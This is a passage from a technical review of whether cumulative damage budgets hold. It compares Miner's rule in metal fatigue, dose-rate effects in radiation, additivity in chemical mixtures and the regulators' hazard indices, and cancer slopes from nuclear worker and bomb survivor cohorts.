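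These two mechanisms can make a high load protective, which seems to contradict the usual result of two-block tests. The difference probably depends on whether the specimen is already cracked when the high load is applied. A smooth specimen spends much of its life without a significant crack, and a high load can start one early. In a cracked specimen, a brief overload may mainly slow the crack's growth.

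A crack also makes loads below the endurance limit dangerous. Slange, Deul and colleagues (2026), in *Effective notch stress, random fatigue limit, and non-linear damage accumulation-based CA-VA fatigue*, model this as a limit that falls as damage builds up:

current limit = original limit × (1 − d)^ζ,

where d is the share of the damage needed for failure that has already occurred. They fitted the model to tests of about 480 welded joints from earlier studies, and their best estimate of ζ, after a correction for average stress, was 3.17. On that figure, the endurance limit falls by half when a part has taken only a fifth of the damage that breaks it. However, the 95 percent confidence interval for ζ runs from 1.12 to 14.32. After the same fifth of the damage, the limit could be anywhere from 78 percent of its original value to 4 percent. The researchers blame the shortage of tests at very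 high numbers of cycles.

Zhang and Maddox looked for the effect directly. Their full loading pattern was a block of about 207,000 cycles, with one cycle at the largest stress range and 148,438 at a range 4 percent as large. If damage rises with the cube of the range, those smallest cycles together do 9.5 times as much damage as the single largest one. They began with a pattern containing only cycles above the endurance limit, then added smaller and smaller cycles in later tests.

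If the added cycles were harmless, the joints would survive more and more of them, and the damage sum at failure would rise. If they did as much damage as the rule predicts from larger cycles, the sum would stay about the same. In some cases, cycles well below the limit did full damage. The smallest cycle that did so depended on the strength of the joint, so a single cut-off would not suit every design.

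### Loading closer to real service

Outside laboratories, structures rarely carry a long block of one load followed by a long block of another. A bridge carries lorries and cars in mixed order, and a ship meets waves of all sizes. For practical use, the rule mainly needs to work for mixtures like these.

eFatigue's *Damage Summation Technical Background* puts the damage sum at failure between 0.3 and 1.0 for typical loading histories, and at about 1.0 for random loading. But Hectors and De Waele describe a much less favourable review by Schütz, who found test programmes with random loads in which Miner's rule overestimated life by a factor of ten or more.

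The best recent data come from welded steel. Deul, Slange and colleagues (2026), in *Validity of High-cycle Variable Amplitude Lifetime Estimates of Steel Welded Joints*, compiled 372 tests with loads in random order. The mean damage sum at failure was about 1.1, remarkably close to the value of 1 predicted by a rule that ignores order. But the database was meant to represent bridges and similar structures, and it left out tests with isolated overloads or with peaks far above the other loads. Order should matter most under those conditions, so the result supports the rule for well-mixed loading but provides little evidence about how well it works for a structure exposed to one exceptional storm.

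A mean of 1.1 is also compatible with many early failures. Design standards allow for scatter with a cautious curve of stress against life, below which only a small percentage of joints should fail. The target is 5 percent in the forthcoming version of the European standard, Eurocode 3, but 16 percent of the joints in the database failed earlier than predicted. For the British standard, the target is 2.5 percent, and 9 percent failed early.

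Most of the excess came from one set of tests by Fisher and colleagues, in which an unusually large share of the cycles lay below the endurance limit. Without those tests, early failures dropped to 3 percent for the European standard and 1 percent for the British one. The Fisher tests should still count, because many real structures also spend most of their lives carrying small loads. They suggest that the rule's most serious error in service may come from how it counts small cycles rather than from the order of large ones.

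Zhang and Maddox found another problem with the rule when they applied the same stress ranges, in the same numbers and random order, in three ways. Every cycle went down from a fixed maximum stress in the first version, swung around a fixed average in the second, and rose from a fixed minimum in the third. The rule predicts the same life for all three because it counts only the range of each cycle. But the damage sum at failure and the speed of crack growth both depended strongly on the version.

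These tests changed more than the order, because the small cycles took place under high tension in one version and low tension in another. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to interactions between successive stresses. As with a pure sequence effect, two parts with identical entries in a budget's record can be in very different condition.

They were following up work by Gurney, who had tested many welded joints under varying loads. Gurney found the rule correct or cautious when the loading pattern ran for more than about 1,000 cycles before repeating and the average stress was similar to that in the original life tests. The rule tended to be unsafe when the pattern repeated after fewer than about 100 cycles, or when the average stress was high.

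### Splitting a radiation dose

Living cells repair some of their damage between exposures, so radiation experiments often keep the total dose fixed and change the time over which it arrives. The linear-quadratic model predicts what should happen:

effect = aD + bD²,

with D in grays, a for single tracks and b for pairs of tracks.

Let a and b both be 0.1. A single dose of 2 grays has an effect of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If the same dose is split into two doses of 1 gray, with time for full repair between them, each has an effect of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the total is 0.4. Ten doses of 0.2 grays have a total effect of 0.24. Dividing the dose further never brings the effect below 0.2, which is the part caused by single-track damage and does not depend on timing.

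The missing 0.2 in the two-dose case comes from pairs of one track from each dose. If cells repair only half of the relevant damage before the second dose, half of those pairs still count, and the effect is 0.5. The number of such pairs is proportional to the product of the two doses, which is the same in either order. The model therefore predicts that the effect of two unequal doses depends on the interval between them but not on their order.

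Elkind and colleagues pioneered the split-dose experiment with hamster cells grown in dishes. In their 1965 results, a single dose of about 15.6 grays left 0.5 percent of the cells able to multiply. When the researchers split the same total into two roughly equal doses, survival rose as the gap between doses lengthened, up to about two hours, and then levelled off at 2 percent, four times the single-dose level. They kept the cells at room temperature during the gap, which stopped them from moving through their cycle of growth and division.

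At body temperature, a longer gap between doses did not always improve cell survival. Survival rose as the gap increased over the first few hours, then fell to a low point at around five hours. Cells that survive a first dose tend to be in a resistant phase of the cell cycle, and by then many of them had moved into a more sensitive one.

These doses were more than 150 times the 100 milligrays that the ICRP treats as the top of the low range. In the linear-quadratic model, the surviving fraction of cells is e^(−effect), so we can calculate a and b from the two survival figures if the halves were equal and repair was complete. This gives about 0.16 for a and 0.011 for b. At 15.6 grays, pairs of tracks account for about half of the effect. At 100 milligrays they account for less than 1 percent, so splitting the dose would make almost no difference. This is a rough calculation from two numbers,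 and it concerns cell death, not cancer. But it illustrates why a budget that adds up low doses can still be accurate even if timing has a large effect at high doses.

### Slow exposure in animals

Russell and Kelly's 1982 analysis of mutations in mice is a more relevant test, because a mutation, unlike a dead cell, can be passed on. The researchers exposed male mice to radiation at different rates, bred them, and checked the offspring for mutations in a few genes with visible effects, such as coat colour. For the same dose, exposure at roughly 0.7 to 0.9 grays a minute caused about three times as many mutations as slow exposure.

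Below about 8 milligrays a minute, reducing the dose rate by a further factor of a thousand did not change the number of mutations per unit of dose. If all the exposures in a cumulative budget are slow enough, their exact rates therefore stop mattering, and the total is a reasonable guide to harm. A worker's 20 millisieverts in a year would be far below 8 milligrays a minute if it arrived evenly.

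Mutations in sperm-forming cells may not be a good model for cancer. Long-term animal studies often change the rate and the total dose together. Tanaka and colleagues (2003) exposed mice for about 400 days to 0.05, 1.1 or 21 milligrays a day, with 500 males and 500 females in each group. At the highest rate, both sexes lived more than 100 days less than unexposed mice. At the middle rate, only females had significantly shorter lives, by about 20 days, and at the lowest rate neither sex did. The total dose also rose with the rate, from 20 milligrays to 8 grays. The experiment shows that slow exposure can shorten life, but not how much worse the same 8 grays would have been if given in an afternoon.

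### A small dose before a large one

The linear-quadratic model does not account for the protection that a small dose sometimes gives against a larger one. Olivieri, Bodycote and Wolff (1984) grew human white blood cells with a weakly radioactive ingredient of DNA, which gave the cells a small, continuous dose. They then exposed these cells, and others grown without the radioactive ingredient, to 1.5 grays of X-rays and counted the broken chromosomes. The cells that received both exposures had fewer breaks than the sum of the two separate effects, and often fewer than the cells that received only X-rays.

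In later experiments, Wolff's group gave cells a priming dose of about 10 milligrays of X-rays several hours before the same 1.5 grays, and found roughly half as many breaks as without priming. The primed cells had less damage despite a larger total dose, which is inconsistent with any rule, linear or not, in which harm rises with the total.

This adaptive response depends on the order of the doses, unlike the effect of splitting a dose into equal parts. A small dose can prepare the cell for a large one only if it comes first.

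The adaptive response has limited importance for a dose budget. The protection is brief, and the experiments measure it against a second dose of 1.5 grays, which is 15 times the top of the low range and more than most workers ever receive. Cells from some donors show no response. To lower the risk from many small doses, the response would have to protect cells against those doses, and fewer broken chromosomes after 1.5 grays is only indirect evidence that it does.

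### Correcting for rate and order

Much of the evidence on cancer risk from radiation comes from the survivors of the atomic bombs, who received their doses almost instantly. To estimate the risk from slow or small exposures, the ICRP divided the risk per unit of dose by 2 in its 2007 recommendations. The National Research Council preferred a divisor of 1.5 in its 2006 report.

This divisor combines two corrections. The low-dose effectiveness factor is the risk per unit of dose at high doses divided by the risk per unit at low doses. The dose-rate effectiveness factor is the risk per unit of dose from fast exposure divided by the risk per unit from slow exposure. The ICRP set up Task Group 91 to review the evidence on both. *Major Conclusions TG91 Workshop* (Rühm, 2025) summarises the group's findings. According to the ICRP's April minutes (ICRP, 2026), the full report is final and due for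 publication in 2026.

| Evidence | Low-dose factor | Dose-rate factor |
|---|---|---|
| Mutations and other changes in cells | About 4 or less | About 4 or less |
| Life-shortening and solid cancers in animals | Close to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Solid cancers in people | 1 to 2 | About 1 to 3 |

The low-dose factor for people comes from the bomb survivors, whose risk of death from solid cancer per gray is about twice as high at 1 gray as at 0.01 grays. The linear-quadratic model gives a similar ratio when a and b are equal, as in the example above: (0.1 + 0.1)/(0.1 + 0.001) = 1.98.

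Task Group 91 concludes that values much above 3 or below 1 are unlikely for either factor. A factor of 1 would mean that slow exposure is as harmful as fast exposure, while a factor of 3 would mean that 100 millisieverts received slowly carry the same risk as about 33 received at once. The group took no position on whether the ICRP should keep using a combined divisor.

Dividing by 2 changes the slope of the straight line between dose and risk, but all slow doses still add up in the same way. This correction would fail only if the factor still varied with dose rate at the rates workers experience. The ICRP group counts anything under 0.1 milligrays a minute, averaged over about an hour, as a low rate. In Russell and Kelly's mice, the flat range began at a rate about 80 times higher.

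Fatigue engineers have no comparable factor for order, since the same overload can help one part and harm another. They mainly compensate by retiring a part before the damage sum reaches 1. Slange and colleagues, citing the International Institute of Welding's 2024 recommendations, report that guidelines and codes often allow a maximum of 0.5 or 0.2. Eurocode 3 still uses 1. The British standard generally does too, but describes 0.5 as more realistic when the loading includes high tension or its pattern is uncertain.

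A lower limit is costly because it generally requires more steel. If life falls with the cube of the stress range, a designer who wants to keep the same service life must reduce stresses by about 21 percent to meet a limit of 0.5, and by about 42 percent to meet a limit of 0.2.

The figures 0.5 and 0.2 do not appear to come from an explicit reliability calculation. Slange and colleagues did one with their own model, in which the average joint fails at a sum close to 1, and still arrived at an allowable sum of 0.2. Much of the reduction is needed because apparently identical joints have very different fatigue lives. The researchers nevertheless consider a similar limit in existing guidelines too conservative.

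Deul and colleagues raise a more basic objection to lowering the limit. The standards they tested already underestimate the life of joints that carry mostly large cycles and overestimate the life of joints that carry mostly small ones. A lower limit shortens both predictions, so it protects the second group by making the first stronger than necessary. They would rather change the stress-life curve below the endurance limit, so that small cycles count for more and large ones count as before. This is a good argument because the change corrects the error where it arises, although it does not address residual stress or overloads.

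### Why engineers keep Miner's rule

Engineers have proposed many alternatives, but none has won general acceptance. Meggiolaro mentions a 1998 survey that listed 56 rules for accumulating fatigue damage, and many more have appeared since.

Engineers still use Miner's rule partly because most of the alternatives require information that a designer does not have. Miner's rule needs only a count of cycles at each stress. A formula that accounts for order also needs the sequence of loads, and nobody knows in advance when a bridge will carry its heaviest lorry. Many of the newer models also contain constants that engineers would have to measure for each material, and some of these models have little evidence behind them. Hectors and De Waele describe one 2019 model that its developers tested against a single experiment.

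More elaborate rules can also go wrong in new conditions. Chen and colleagues tested stainless steel by pulling and pushing it and then twisting it, or the reverse. Miner's rule and the two more sophisticated rules they tried all overestimated the steel's life. Meggiolaro concludes that nonlinear rules are generally not robust and recommends Miner's rule for parts that are pulled and twisted at once. His own tests of such loading modestly support the rule. It predicted the life to within about 1 percent for one combination of three loading patterns, but was off by about 50 percent for another combination of two patterns.

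The strongest alternative to Miner's rule is Manson and Halford's double linear damage rule, which divides a part's life into two phases and adds up the life fractions separately in each. In their comparison with experiments, Miner's rule overestimated life by 37 percent on average and the double rule by 12 percent. Both rules use the same life data, so a lack of data doesn't justify ignoring the double rule, and habit is probably part of the reason people do.

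But the double rule also needs a safety margin. Costa and colleagues tested both rules on welded aluminium under varying loads and found the double rule significantly more accurate. Both rules still greatly overestimated fatigue life when the loads pulled and pushed equally hard. A designer who has to cut the allowed damage sum to a half or a fifth anyway has little reason to change rules to gain 25 percentage points.

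## Laboratory tests of harmful substances in combination

The experiments on metal and living cells varied the order or rate of one kind of exposure. Anyone who sets a single budget for several kinds also assumes that they do not interact. Toxicologists test this assumption by exposing animals, plants or cells to two or more chemicals together and checking whether the mixture does more harm than the sum of the chemicals' separate effects. They must first choose a rule for adding those effects, because percentages of harm do not simply add up. For example, three poisons that each kill 40 percent of the fish in a tank cannot together kill 120 percent.

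### Two rules of addition

Loewe and Muischnek proposed concentration addition in 1926. Suppose that chemical A alone affects half of the test animals at a concentration EC_A, and chemical B alone does so at EC_B. The rule predicts that a mixture with concentrations c_A and c_B will affect half of them when

c_A/EC_A + c_B/EC_B = 1.

Each term is a fraction of the dose that would produce the effect alone, so the formula has the same form as Miner's damage sum. The reasoning is that B acts like a diluted version of A. If B is ten times weaker, ten units of B can replace one unit of A without changing the result.

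Bliss published the other standard rule, independent action, in 1939. He treated death from a poison as a chance event. If two poisons act on separate targets, the chance of surviving both is the product of the chances of surviving each. If A alone kills 20 percent and B alone kills 30 percent, 56 percent survive the mixture (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56) and 44 percent die.

Independent action and concentration addition can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of chemicals. Suppose each chemical alone affects a share D²/(1 + D²) of the animals, where D = 1 is the dose that affects half of them. A dose of 0.5 of either chemical then affects 20 percent. For 0.5 of each together, independent action predicts 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent. Concentration addition treats the two half doses as one full dose and predicts 50 percent. If an experiment finds 50 percent, the pair shows synergy under independent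 action but not under concentration addition. A result of 45 percent would be synergy under independent action but antagonism (less harm than predicted) under concentration addition.

If A and B are the same chemical from two bottles, two half doses must have the same effect as one whole dose, yet under independent action the chemical would count as synergistic with itself. Concentration addition can fail when one poison attacks the liver and another the nerves, because half a dose of each need not have the same effect as a whole dose of either.

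The two rules agree if the share of animals that escape harm falls exponentially with dose, because e^(−x) times e^(−y) equals e^(−(x+y)). The hit model of radiation has this shape, so the choice of rule would make no difference for it. On a curve that starts flat and then steepens, as in the example, concentration addition predicts more harm than the other rule.

The choice between independent action and concentration addition also matters in real data. Martin, Scholze and colleagues (2021), in *Ten years of research on synergisms and antagonisms in chemical mixtures*, looked at 34 mixtures that earlier researchers had judged by independent action. Of these, 21 were synergistic under independent action but only 8 under concentration addition. In a dispute over pesticide mixtures, LeBlanc and Wang took the strict view that nobody should invoke synergy without first ruling out both kinds of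 addition. Hayes (2006), in *Chemical Mixtures*, replied that his team had never used that word.

Concentration addition is the natural rule for a budget because it produces a weighted total, with weights of 1/EC_A and 1/EC_B. These weights may depend on the level of harm. For example, A might be ten times as potent as B at causing slight harm but only twice as potent at causing severe harm. A regulator can still keep harm below a chosen level by capping the total calculated with the weights for that level, but the same total would not predict harm at other levels.

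### Something from "nothing"

The rules' predictions differ most when there are many small doses. If eight chemicals with the same curve as before are each present at a dose that alone produces 1 percent of the maximum effect, independent action predicts a combined effect of 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7 percent of the maximum. Concentration addition adds the eight doses of about 0.1 to get 0.8, and predicts 39 percent.

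Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "nothing"*, tested eight chemicals that weakly imitate oestrogen, including bisphenol A, used in plastics, and genistein, found in soya. They applied the chemicals together to yeast cells engineered to respond to oestrogen, in proportions chosen so that none would dominate. Each chemical's concentration was well below both its 1 percent level and its no-observed-effect concentration, the highest tested concentration with no detectable effect. The mixture nevertheless had a substantial effect. Concentration addition predicted this effect closely, while independent action and a simple sum of the separate effects clearly underestimated it.

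Keeping each chemical below its own threshold does not guarantee that the mixture is harmless. If an effect begins only when the weighted total of the doses passes some level, eight chemicals that are each at a quarter of their own threshold add up to twice the amount needed. Under independent action, separate thresholds do protect against a mixture, but only if each dose has no effect at all. A no-observed-effect concentration does not establish this, because an experiment can easily miss a small effect.

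The yeast test was a favourable case for concentration addition, since all eight chemicals imitated the same hormone in a single type of cell. Brian and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish*, found the same pattern in live fish. They exposed fathead minnows to five oestrogenic chemicals and measured a yolk protein that oestrogen induces. At concentrations where each chemical had no effect alone, the mixture produced more than 50 percent of the response.

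*Including a Mixture Allocation Factor in the REACH Revision is Crucial* (Backhaus, Scholze and colleagues, 2025) cites another experiment, in which 15 phthalates and pesticides together caused malformations of the reproductive tract in rats, although each dose was too low to cause observable harm alone. These chemicals act by different mechanisms, so concentration addition can apply even when one chemical does not act like a dilution of another. But different mechanisms can disrupt the same stage of development, and the result does not show that the effects of a liver poison and a nerve poison would add up this way.

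### How often chemicals interact

In *Quantifying Synergy*, Cedergreen (2014) collected tests of pesticides, metals and antifoulants (substances that keep organisms from growing on ships' hulls). She counted a mixture as synergistic if it produced its effect at less than half the concentration that concentration addition predicted. Martin and colleagues later applied the same twofold limit to a broader set of experiments, all of which appeared to depart from concentration addition.

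| Mixtures | Number | Synergy | Within twofold of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of pesticides (Cedergreen) | 194 | 7% | 88% |
| Pairs of metals (Cedergreen) | 21 | 3% | 86% |
| Pairs of antifoulants (Cedergreen) | 103 | 26% | 64% |
| Apparent interactions, recalculated (Martin and colleagues) | 388 | 20% | 65% |

(Three percent of 21 is less than one pair, so the figure for metals cannot be exact.)

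In Cedergreen's data, the effective concentration was rarely less than a tenth of the predicted value. Synergy was also concentrated in a few families of chemicals. Of 73 synergistic pesticide mixtures, 69 contained an azole fungicide or an insecticide that blocks the nerve enzyme cholinesterase. Azoles inhibit the enzymes that animals use to break down many other chemicals, which makes pyrethroid insecticides more toxic. The herbicide atrazine speeds up the conversion of the insecticide chlorpyrifos into its active form, and in one experiment the toxicity rose fourfold. Since researchers can test chemicals for effects on these enzymes, a regulator could assume additivity for most chemicals and assess those known to cause synergy separately.

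Martin and colleagues started with 1,220 experiments published between 2007 and 2018. They found 557 apparent departures from addition and had enough data to recalculate 388. Of these, 252 were within the twofold limit, 78 were synergistic and 58 were antagonistic. The 136 confirmed interactions make up 11 percent of all the experiments.

This 11 percent could be too low, because 169 claims lacked the data for a recalculation. If all of them were real, the share would be 25 percent. The recalculation also left out cases in which a chemical that is harmless alone strengthens a harmful one. But when a publication reported several results for a mixture, the researchers kept the one furthest from the prediction, which pushes the figure up. Backhaus and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, put relevant departures at only about 5 percent of studies. The 11 percent is the safer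 figure because the counts behind it are public.

The share of mixtures that match the prediction also depends heavily on the twofold limit. Under a stricter standard that Martin and colleagues considered, which allows a departure of roughly a fifth to a quarter, only 19 percent of the 388 mixtures would match. They preferred the wider limit because results from competent laboratories can vary by 30 percent. This variation is a good reason not to call a small departure synergy, but a twofold error in dose can still mean a lot of extra harm. On the curve in the earlier example, a mixture that acts like twice its actual dose affects 80 percent of the animals instead of 50.

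A regulator can allow for such errors by halving the cap, much as some welding guidelines halve the allowed damage sum, but some departures from additivity are far too large for this. In one test on hamster cells, a mixture of five parabens (a family of preservatives) blocked a hormone receptor at a hundredth of the predicted concentration, although similar experiments with parabens found no departure. The synergy between the azole fungicide prochloraz and the pyrethroid insecticide esfenvalerate is more worrying, because its mechanism is well established and it appeared at concentrations that occur in the environment. Under field conditions, the pair immobilised water fleas at about a thirtieth of the predicted concentration.

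### Which combinations researchers test

Cedergreen notes that researchers tend to test chemicals that occur together or that they suspect of synergy, which makes synergy look more common than it is. Manufacturers also select antifoulants that strengthen one another, which probably explains much of the 26 percent. Among 33 antifoulant mixtures with three or four ingredients, 20 were synergistic. The usual laboratory species may bias the results in the other direction, since they are hardy and could be less sensitive than wild ones.

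The experiments also concentrate on outcomes that are inexpensive to measure, such as death, growth and hormone activity. In the collection by Martin and colleagues, 62 percent of the experiments tested only two chemicals, and 6.3 percent used levels found in the environment. Few measured cancer. Of those that did, 75 percent reported synergy, but there were too few to give a reliable rate. The low overall frequency of synergy therefore provides little evidence about cancer, including the effects of smoking combined with asbestos or radon.

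Timing is an even larger gap, because only about three of the 1,220 experiments (0.25 percent) gave the chemicals one after another. The rest support adding up chemicals that are present together, but a lifetime budget would also have to add this year's dose of one chemical to next year's dose of another. There are reasons to expect order to matter. Azoles seem to inhibit enzymes at high concentrations but stimulate them at low concentrations or over longer periods. Cedergreen describes birds that were more sensitive to certain insecticides after receiving prochloraz, apparently because their bodies activated the insecticides faster.

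Whether harms add up can vary between outcomes in the same animals. Christiansen and colleagues (2009), in *Synergistic Disruption of External Male Sex Organ Development*, gave rats four chemicals that interfere with male hormones. Concentration addition predicted the effects on prostate weight and on several other signs of disrupted development. But Martin and colleagues report that malformations of the penis appeared at a quarter of the predicted dose. A budget based on prostate weight would therefore have been too lenient for the malformations, which are the more serious harm.

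*Mixture Toxicity in Human Health* (2026), a more recent review, still treats synergy as uncommon, but its 7 percent figure is Cedergreen's for pesticides, not a new count. It also cites work by Kortenkamp that found synergy between PFAS, a large family of persistent industrial chemicals, and other hormone-disrupting chemicals at concentrations within the range of human exposure.

Cedergreen argues that regulators should worry more about the number of chemicals than about synergy. If one chemical makes another four times as toxic, the result is no worse than adding three more chemicals of similar strength. People and wildlife are exposed to far more than three, so leaving chemicals out of the total may cause a larger error than assuming that they do not interact. The argument is persuasive for ordinary pollution, where many chemicals each contribute a little, but less so where one strongly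 interacting pair accounts for most of the exposure.

### Budgets for mixtures

Regulators already use concentration addition in the hazard index. An assessor divides the exposure to each chemical by its reference dose, the amount considered acceptable for that chemical alone, and adds the results. A total above 1 means that the combined exposure exceeds the acceptable level. Kortenkamp stresses that the index does not measure the size of the effect. Reference doses include safety margins, so an index of 2 does not mean twice the harm of an index of 1.

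A hazard index can include only chemicals that have been identified and have a reference dose. Backhaus and colleagues report that unidentified chemicals may cause more than 90 percent of the toxic effects observed in environmental and human samples. They therefore support a mixture allocation factor, also called a mixture assessment factor, which divides the budget in advance. With a factor of 5, no chemical may use more than a fifth of its own limit, and producers whose chemicals already stay below that level don't have to change anything. Proposed factors range from 5 to 100, and Backhaus and colleagues suggest starting at 5.

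Dividing each chemical's limit by a factor of 5 avoids a running total, but it guarantees a safe sum only for up to five chemicals. Twenty chemicals that each use a tenth of their original limit would all pass, though together they would use twice the budget. A chemical that uses half of its original limit would fail even if no others were present. The factor is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows the full mixture, but its value has to come from data on typical exposures.

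The European Commission had planned to include the mixture assessment factor in a revision of REACH, the EU's main law on industrial chemicals. In June 2025, Rudén argued for the factor on behalf of 250 scientists in *European Researchers Urge Introduction of the Mixture Assessment Factor*. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version of the revision that September. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), Commissioner Roswall announced on 27 April 2026 that the Commission would not propose a revision, citing the need for legal certainty and predictability. The trade association pinfa lists mixture assessment factors among the ideas the Commission has apparently abandoned or postponed.

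The United States adopted a hazard index for four PFAS in drinking water in 2024. One of them, PFBS, has no limit of its own and counts only in combination with at least one of the others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's PFAS Drinking Water Regulation*. In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to rescind the index, along with the separate limits for the other three chemicals. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Plan Would Revoke Limits on Four PFAS in Drinking Water* reports that a federal appeals court had already refused several requests from the agency to strike them down. Public comments closed on 20 July. In the proposal, the EPA objects only to the procedure it used to adopt the rules, not to adding the chemicals together.

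## Cohort studies of radiation workers, bomb survivors and smokers

Cohort studies can follow people for the decades that cancer takes to develop, which experiments cannot do. Researchers record the exposures of a large group and later compare the death rates of people with high and low total exposures. Unlike experimenters, who can set an exposure exactly, they do not assign the exposures, so people with high totals may also differ from the others in age, smoking or general health.

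### Nuclear workers

The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) combines badge records from France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, followed 309,932 workers. By the end of the study 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers, meaning all cancers except those of the blood and lymph. The researchers compared workers of the same country, sex and socioeconomic status, and of similar age and length of employment, using the formula

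death rate = baseline rate × (1 + βZ).

Z is a worker's cumulative dose in grays, excluding the most recent ten years because a new cancer takes time to develop and cause death. The slope β, called the excess relative rate per gray, was 0.52, so a dose of 1 gray raises the death rate from solid cancer by 52 percent. Few workers received close to 1 gray. The average exposed worker received 20.9 milligrays, which at this slope raises the rate by 1.1 percent.

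The researchers also estimated the slope using only the lower part of the dose range.

| Cumulative doses included | Slope per gray | 90% confidence interval | Rise in death rate on that slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.77 | 52% at 1 gray |
| 0–400 milligrays | 0.63 | 0.34 to 0.92 | 25% at 400 milligrays |
| 0–200 milligrays | 0.97 | 0.55 to 1.39 | 19% at 200 milligrays |
| 0–100 milligrays | 1.12 | 0.45 to 1.80 | 11% at 100 milligrays |
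| 0–50 milligrays | 1.38 | 0.20 to 2.60 | 7% at 50 milligrays |
| 0–20 milligrays | 1.30 | −1.33 to 4.06 | 3% at 20 milligrays |

A threshold at 50 milligrays or more would make the slope zero in the 0–50 milligray range, but the interval for the slope in that range lies above zero. Below 20 milligrays, the data are consistent with a protective effect, no effect, or a slope eight times as steep as the overall one.

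The slope falls when the analysis includes higher doses, which suggests that the line flattens. The evidence for this is weak, since a squared term improved the fit only modestly (P = 0.11). The flattening also disappeared when the researchers excluded either lung cancer or workers whose records suggested radioactive material inside the body. It probably has more to do with who received the highest doses than with how radiation causes cancer. One possible explanation is the healthy worker survivor effect, in which healthier people stay in their jobs longer and so accumulate more dose, hiding part of the harm at the highest doses.

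INWORKS has no records of individual smoking, so the researchers checked for its effect indirectly. If heavily exposed workers had also smoked more, leaving out lung cancer should have cut the slope sharply, but it fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes and low doses of radiation are not known to cause, showed little relation to dose. To check for asbestos, the researchers left out both lung cancer and cancer of the pleura (the lining of the lungs), and the slope was still 0.43. These checks make it unlikely that smoking or asbestos explains most of the result.

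Errors in the dose records are harder to dismiss. The slope was 0.20 for workers hired before 1958 and 1.22 for those hired later. Early badges were less accurate, and random errors tend to flatten the slope, because some workers with high recorded doses actually received less. But the two groups also differed in how long ago they received their doses. If time since exposure matters, some of the sixfold gap could be a real failure of path-independence.

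The formula cannot show whether harm is path-independent, because it assumes that it is. It predicts the same increase for a worker who received 60 milligrays in one year and another who received 2 milligrays a year for 30 years, since both have the same Z once the ten-year lag has passed. A test for curvature checks if f(Z) is a straight line, but does not test whether harm depends on Z alone. The researchers varied the lag between 5 and 20 years and found that 15 years fitted slightly better than 10, but this is a very limited test of timing.

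### Survivors of the atomic bombs

A better test compares the workers with people who received their doses almost at once. The Life Span Study has followed survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki since 1950. Ozasa and colleagues (2012) analysed deaths up to 2003 among 86,611 survivors with estimated doses. For a person exposed at 30, the excess relative risk of death from solid cancer at 70 was 0.42 per gray. When they allowed for a threshold dose, their best estimate of it was zero.

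The survivors' curve bends the opposite way from the workers'. Ozasa and colleagues found that, below 2 grays, risk rose more steeply as the dose increased. Grant and colleagues (2017) studied new cancers instead of deaths and found that excess relative risk rose in a straight line for women, by 0.64 per gray, but curved upwards for men. For men, it was 0.20 at 1 gray and 0.010 at 0.1 grays, so a tenth of the dose carried a twentieth of the excess risk. A 2022 comparison by Alina Brenner and colleagues found that the curve for deaths bent upwards among women too. The difference between women's curves for new cancers and for deaths is hard to attribute to radiation itself. It may come from the mix of cancer types, since cancers of different organs need not follow the same curve.

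For the comparison with workers, Richardson and colleagues use a slope of 0.32 per sievert, from men who were 20 to 60 years old at the time of the bombings. The workers' slope of 0.52 is higher but compatible with it. If slow exposure were half as harmful per unit, as the ICRP's divisor of 2 implies, the workers' slope should have been about 0.16. If the divisor were right, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 3 percent, based on a rough calculation from the two confidence intervals. That counts against a divisor of 2, at least for these workers, and supports adding up slow doses without reducing them.

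The similarity could still be partly a coincidence. The radiation in nuclear plants has lower energy than the radiation from the bombs, and some researchers think it causes more cancer per unit of dose, which could hide a benefit from slow exposure. The survivors were also an unusual group, because the army had already taken many healthy men out of the two cities and the weakest people died soon after the bombings. The overall slopes are similar, but the two studies disagree at low doses, where most workers fall. At 100 milligrays, the curve from Grant and colleagues gives men an excess of about 0.1 per gray, while the workers' slope below 100 milligrays is 1.12, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The survivors' interval is probably too narrow, because it relies on a curve fitted mainly to much higher doses. The outcomes also differ, since the survivor study counts new cancers and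 the worker study counts deaths.

A third group, workers at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, had a dose-response slope three to four times lower than that of INWORKS. Many of them received high doses in the plant's early years, but the size of those doses is very uncertain. Richardson and colleagues do not know why the slopes differ. If the Mayak dose estimates are roughly right, slow exposure may be less harmful than the same dose received all at once.

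More recent evidence comes from medical scans. Smith-Bindman and colleagues (2025) followed about 3.7 million children in the United States and Ontario, of whom 2,961 developed a blood cancer. Children whose bone marrow received a total of 30 milligrays had a 76 percent higher risk than children with no exposure. Blood cancers in children are rare, so even a small dose of radiation can raise the rate by a large percentage, which is far easier to detect than a 2 percent rise in a common cancer. However, doctors scan children who are already unwell, so an undiagnosed cancer may have prompted some of the scans.

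### Harms with a threshold

Cancer is a stochastic effect of radiation, which means that a larger dose makes it more likely but not more severe. Radiation also causes tissue effects, such as skin burns, which appear only above a threshold dose that kills or damages enough cells to impair the tissue. Regulators can set limits safely below these thresholds.

A limit on the summed dose protects poorly against tissue effects because the sum weights each organ by its contribution to overall risk. In the ICRP's current scheme the skin has a weight of 1 percent, so 500 millisieverts to the whole skin adds only 5 millisieverts to a worker's total. Regulators therefore also set separate limits for the skin and the lens of the eye, and a worker has to stay within all of the limits.

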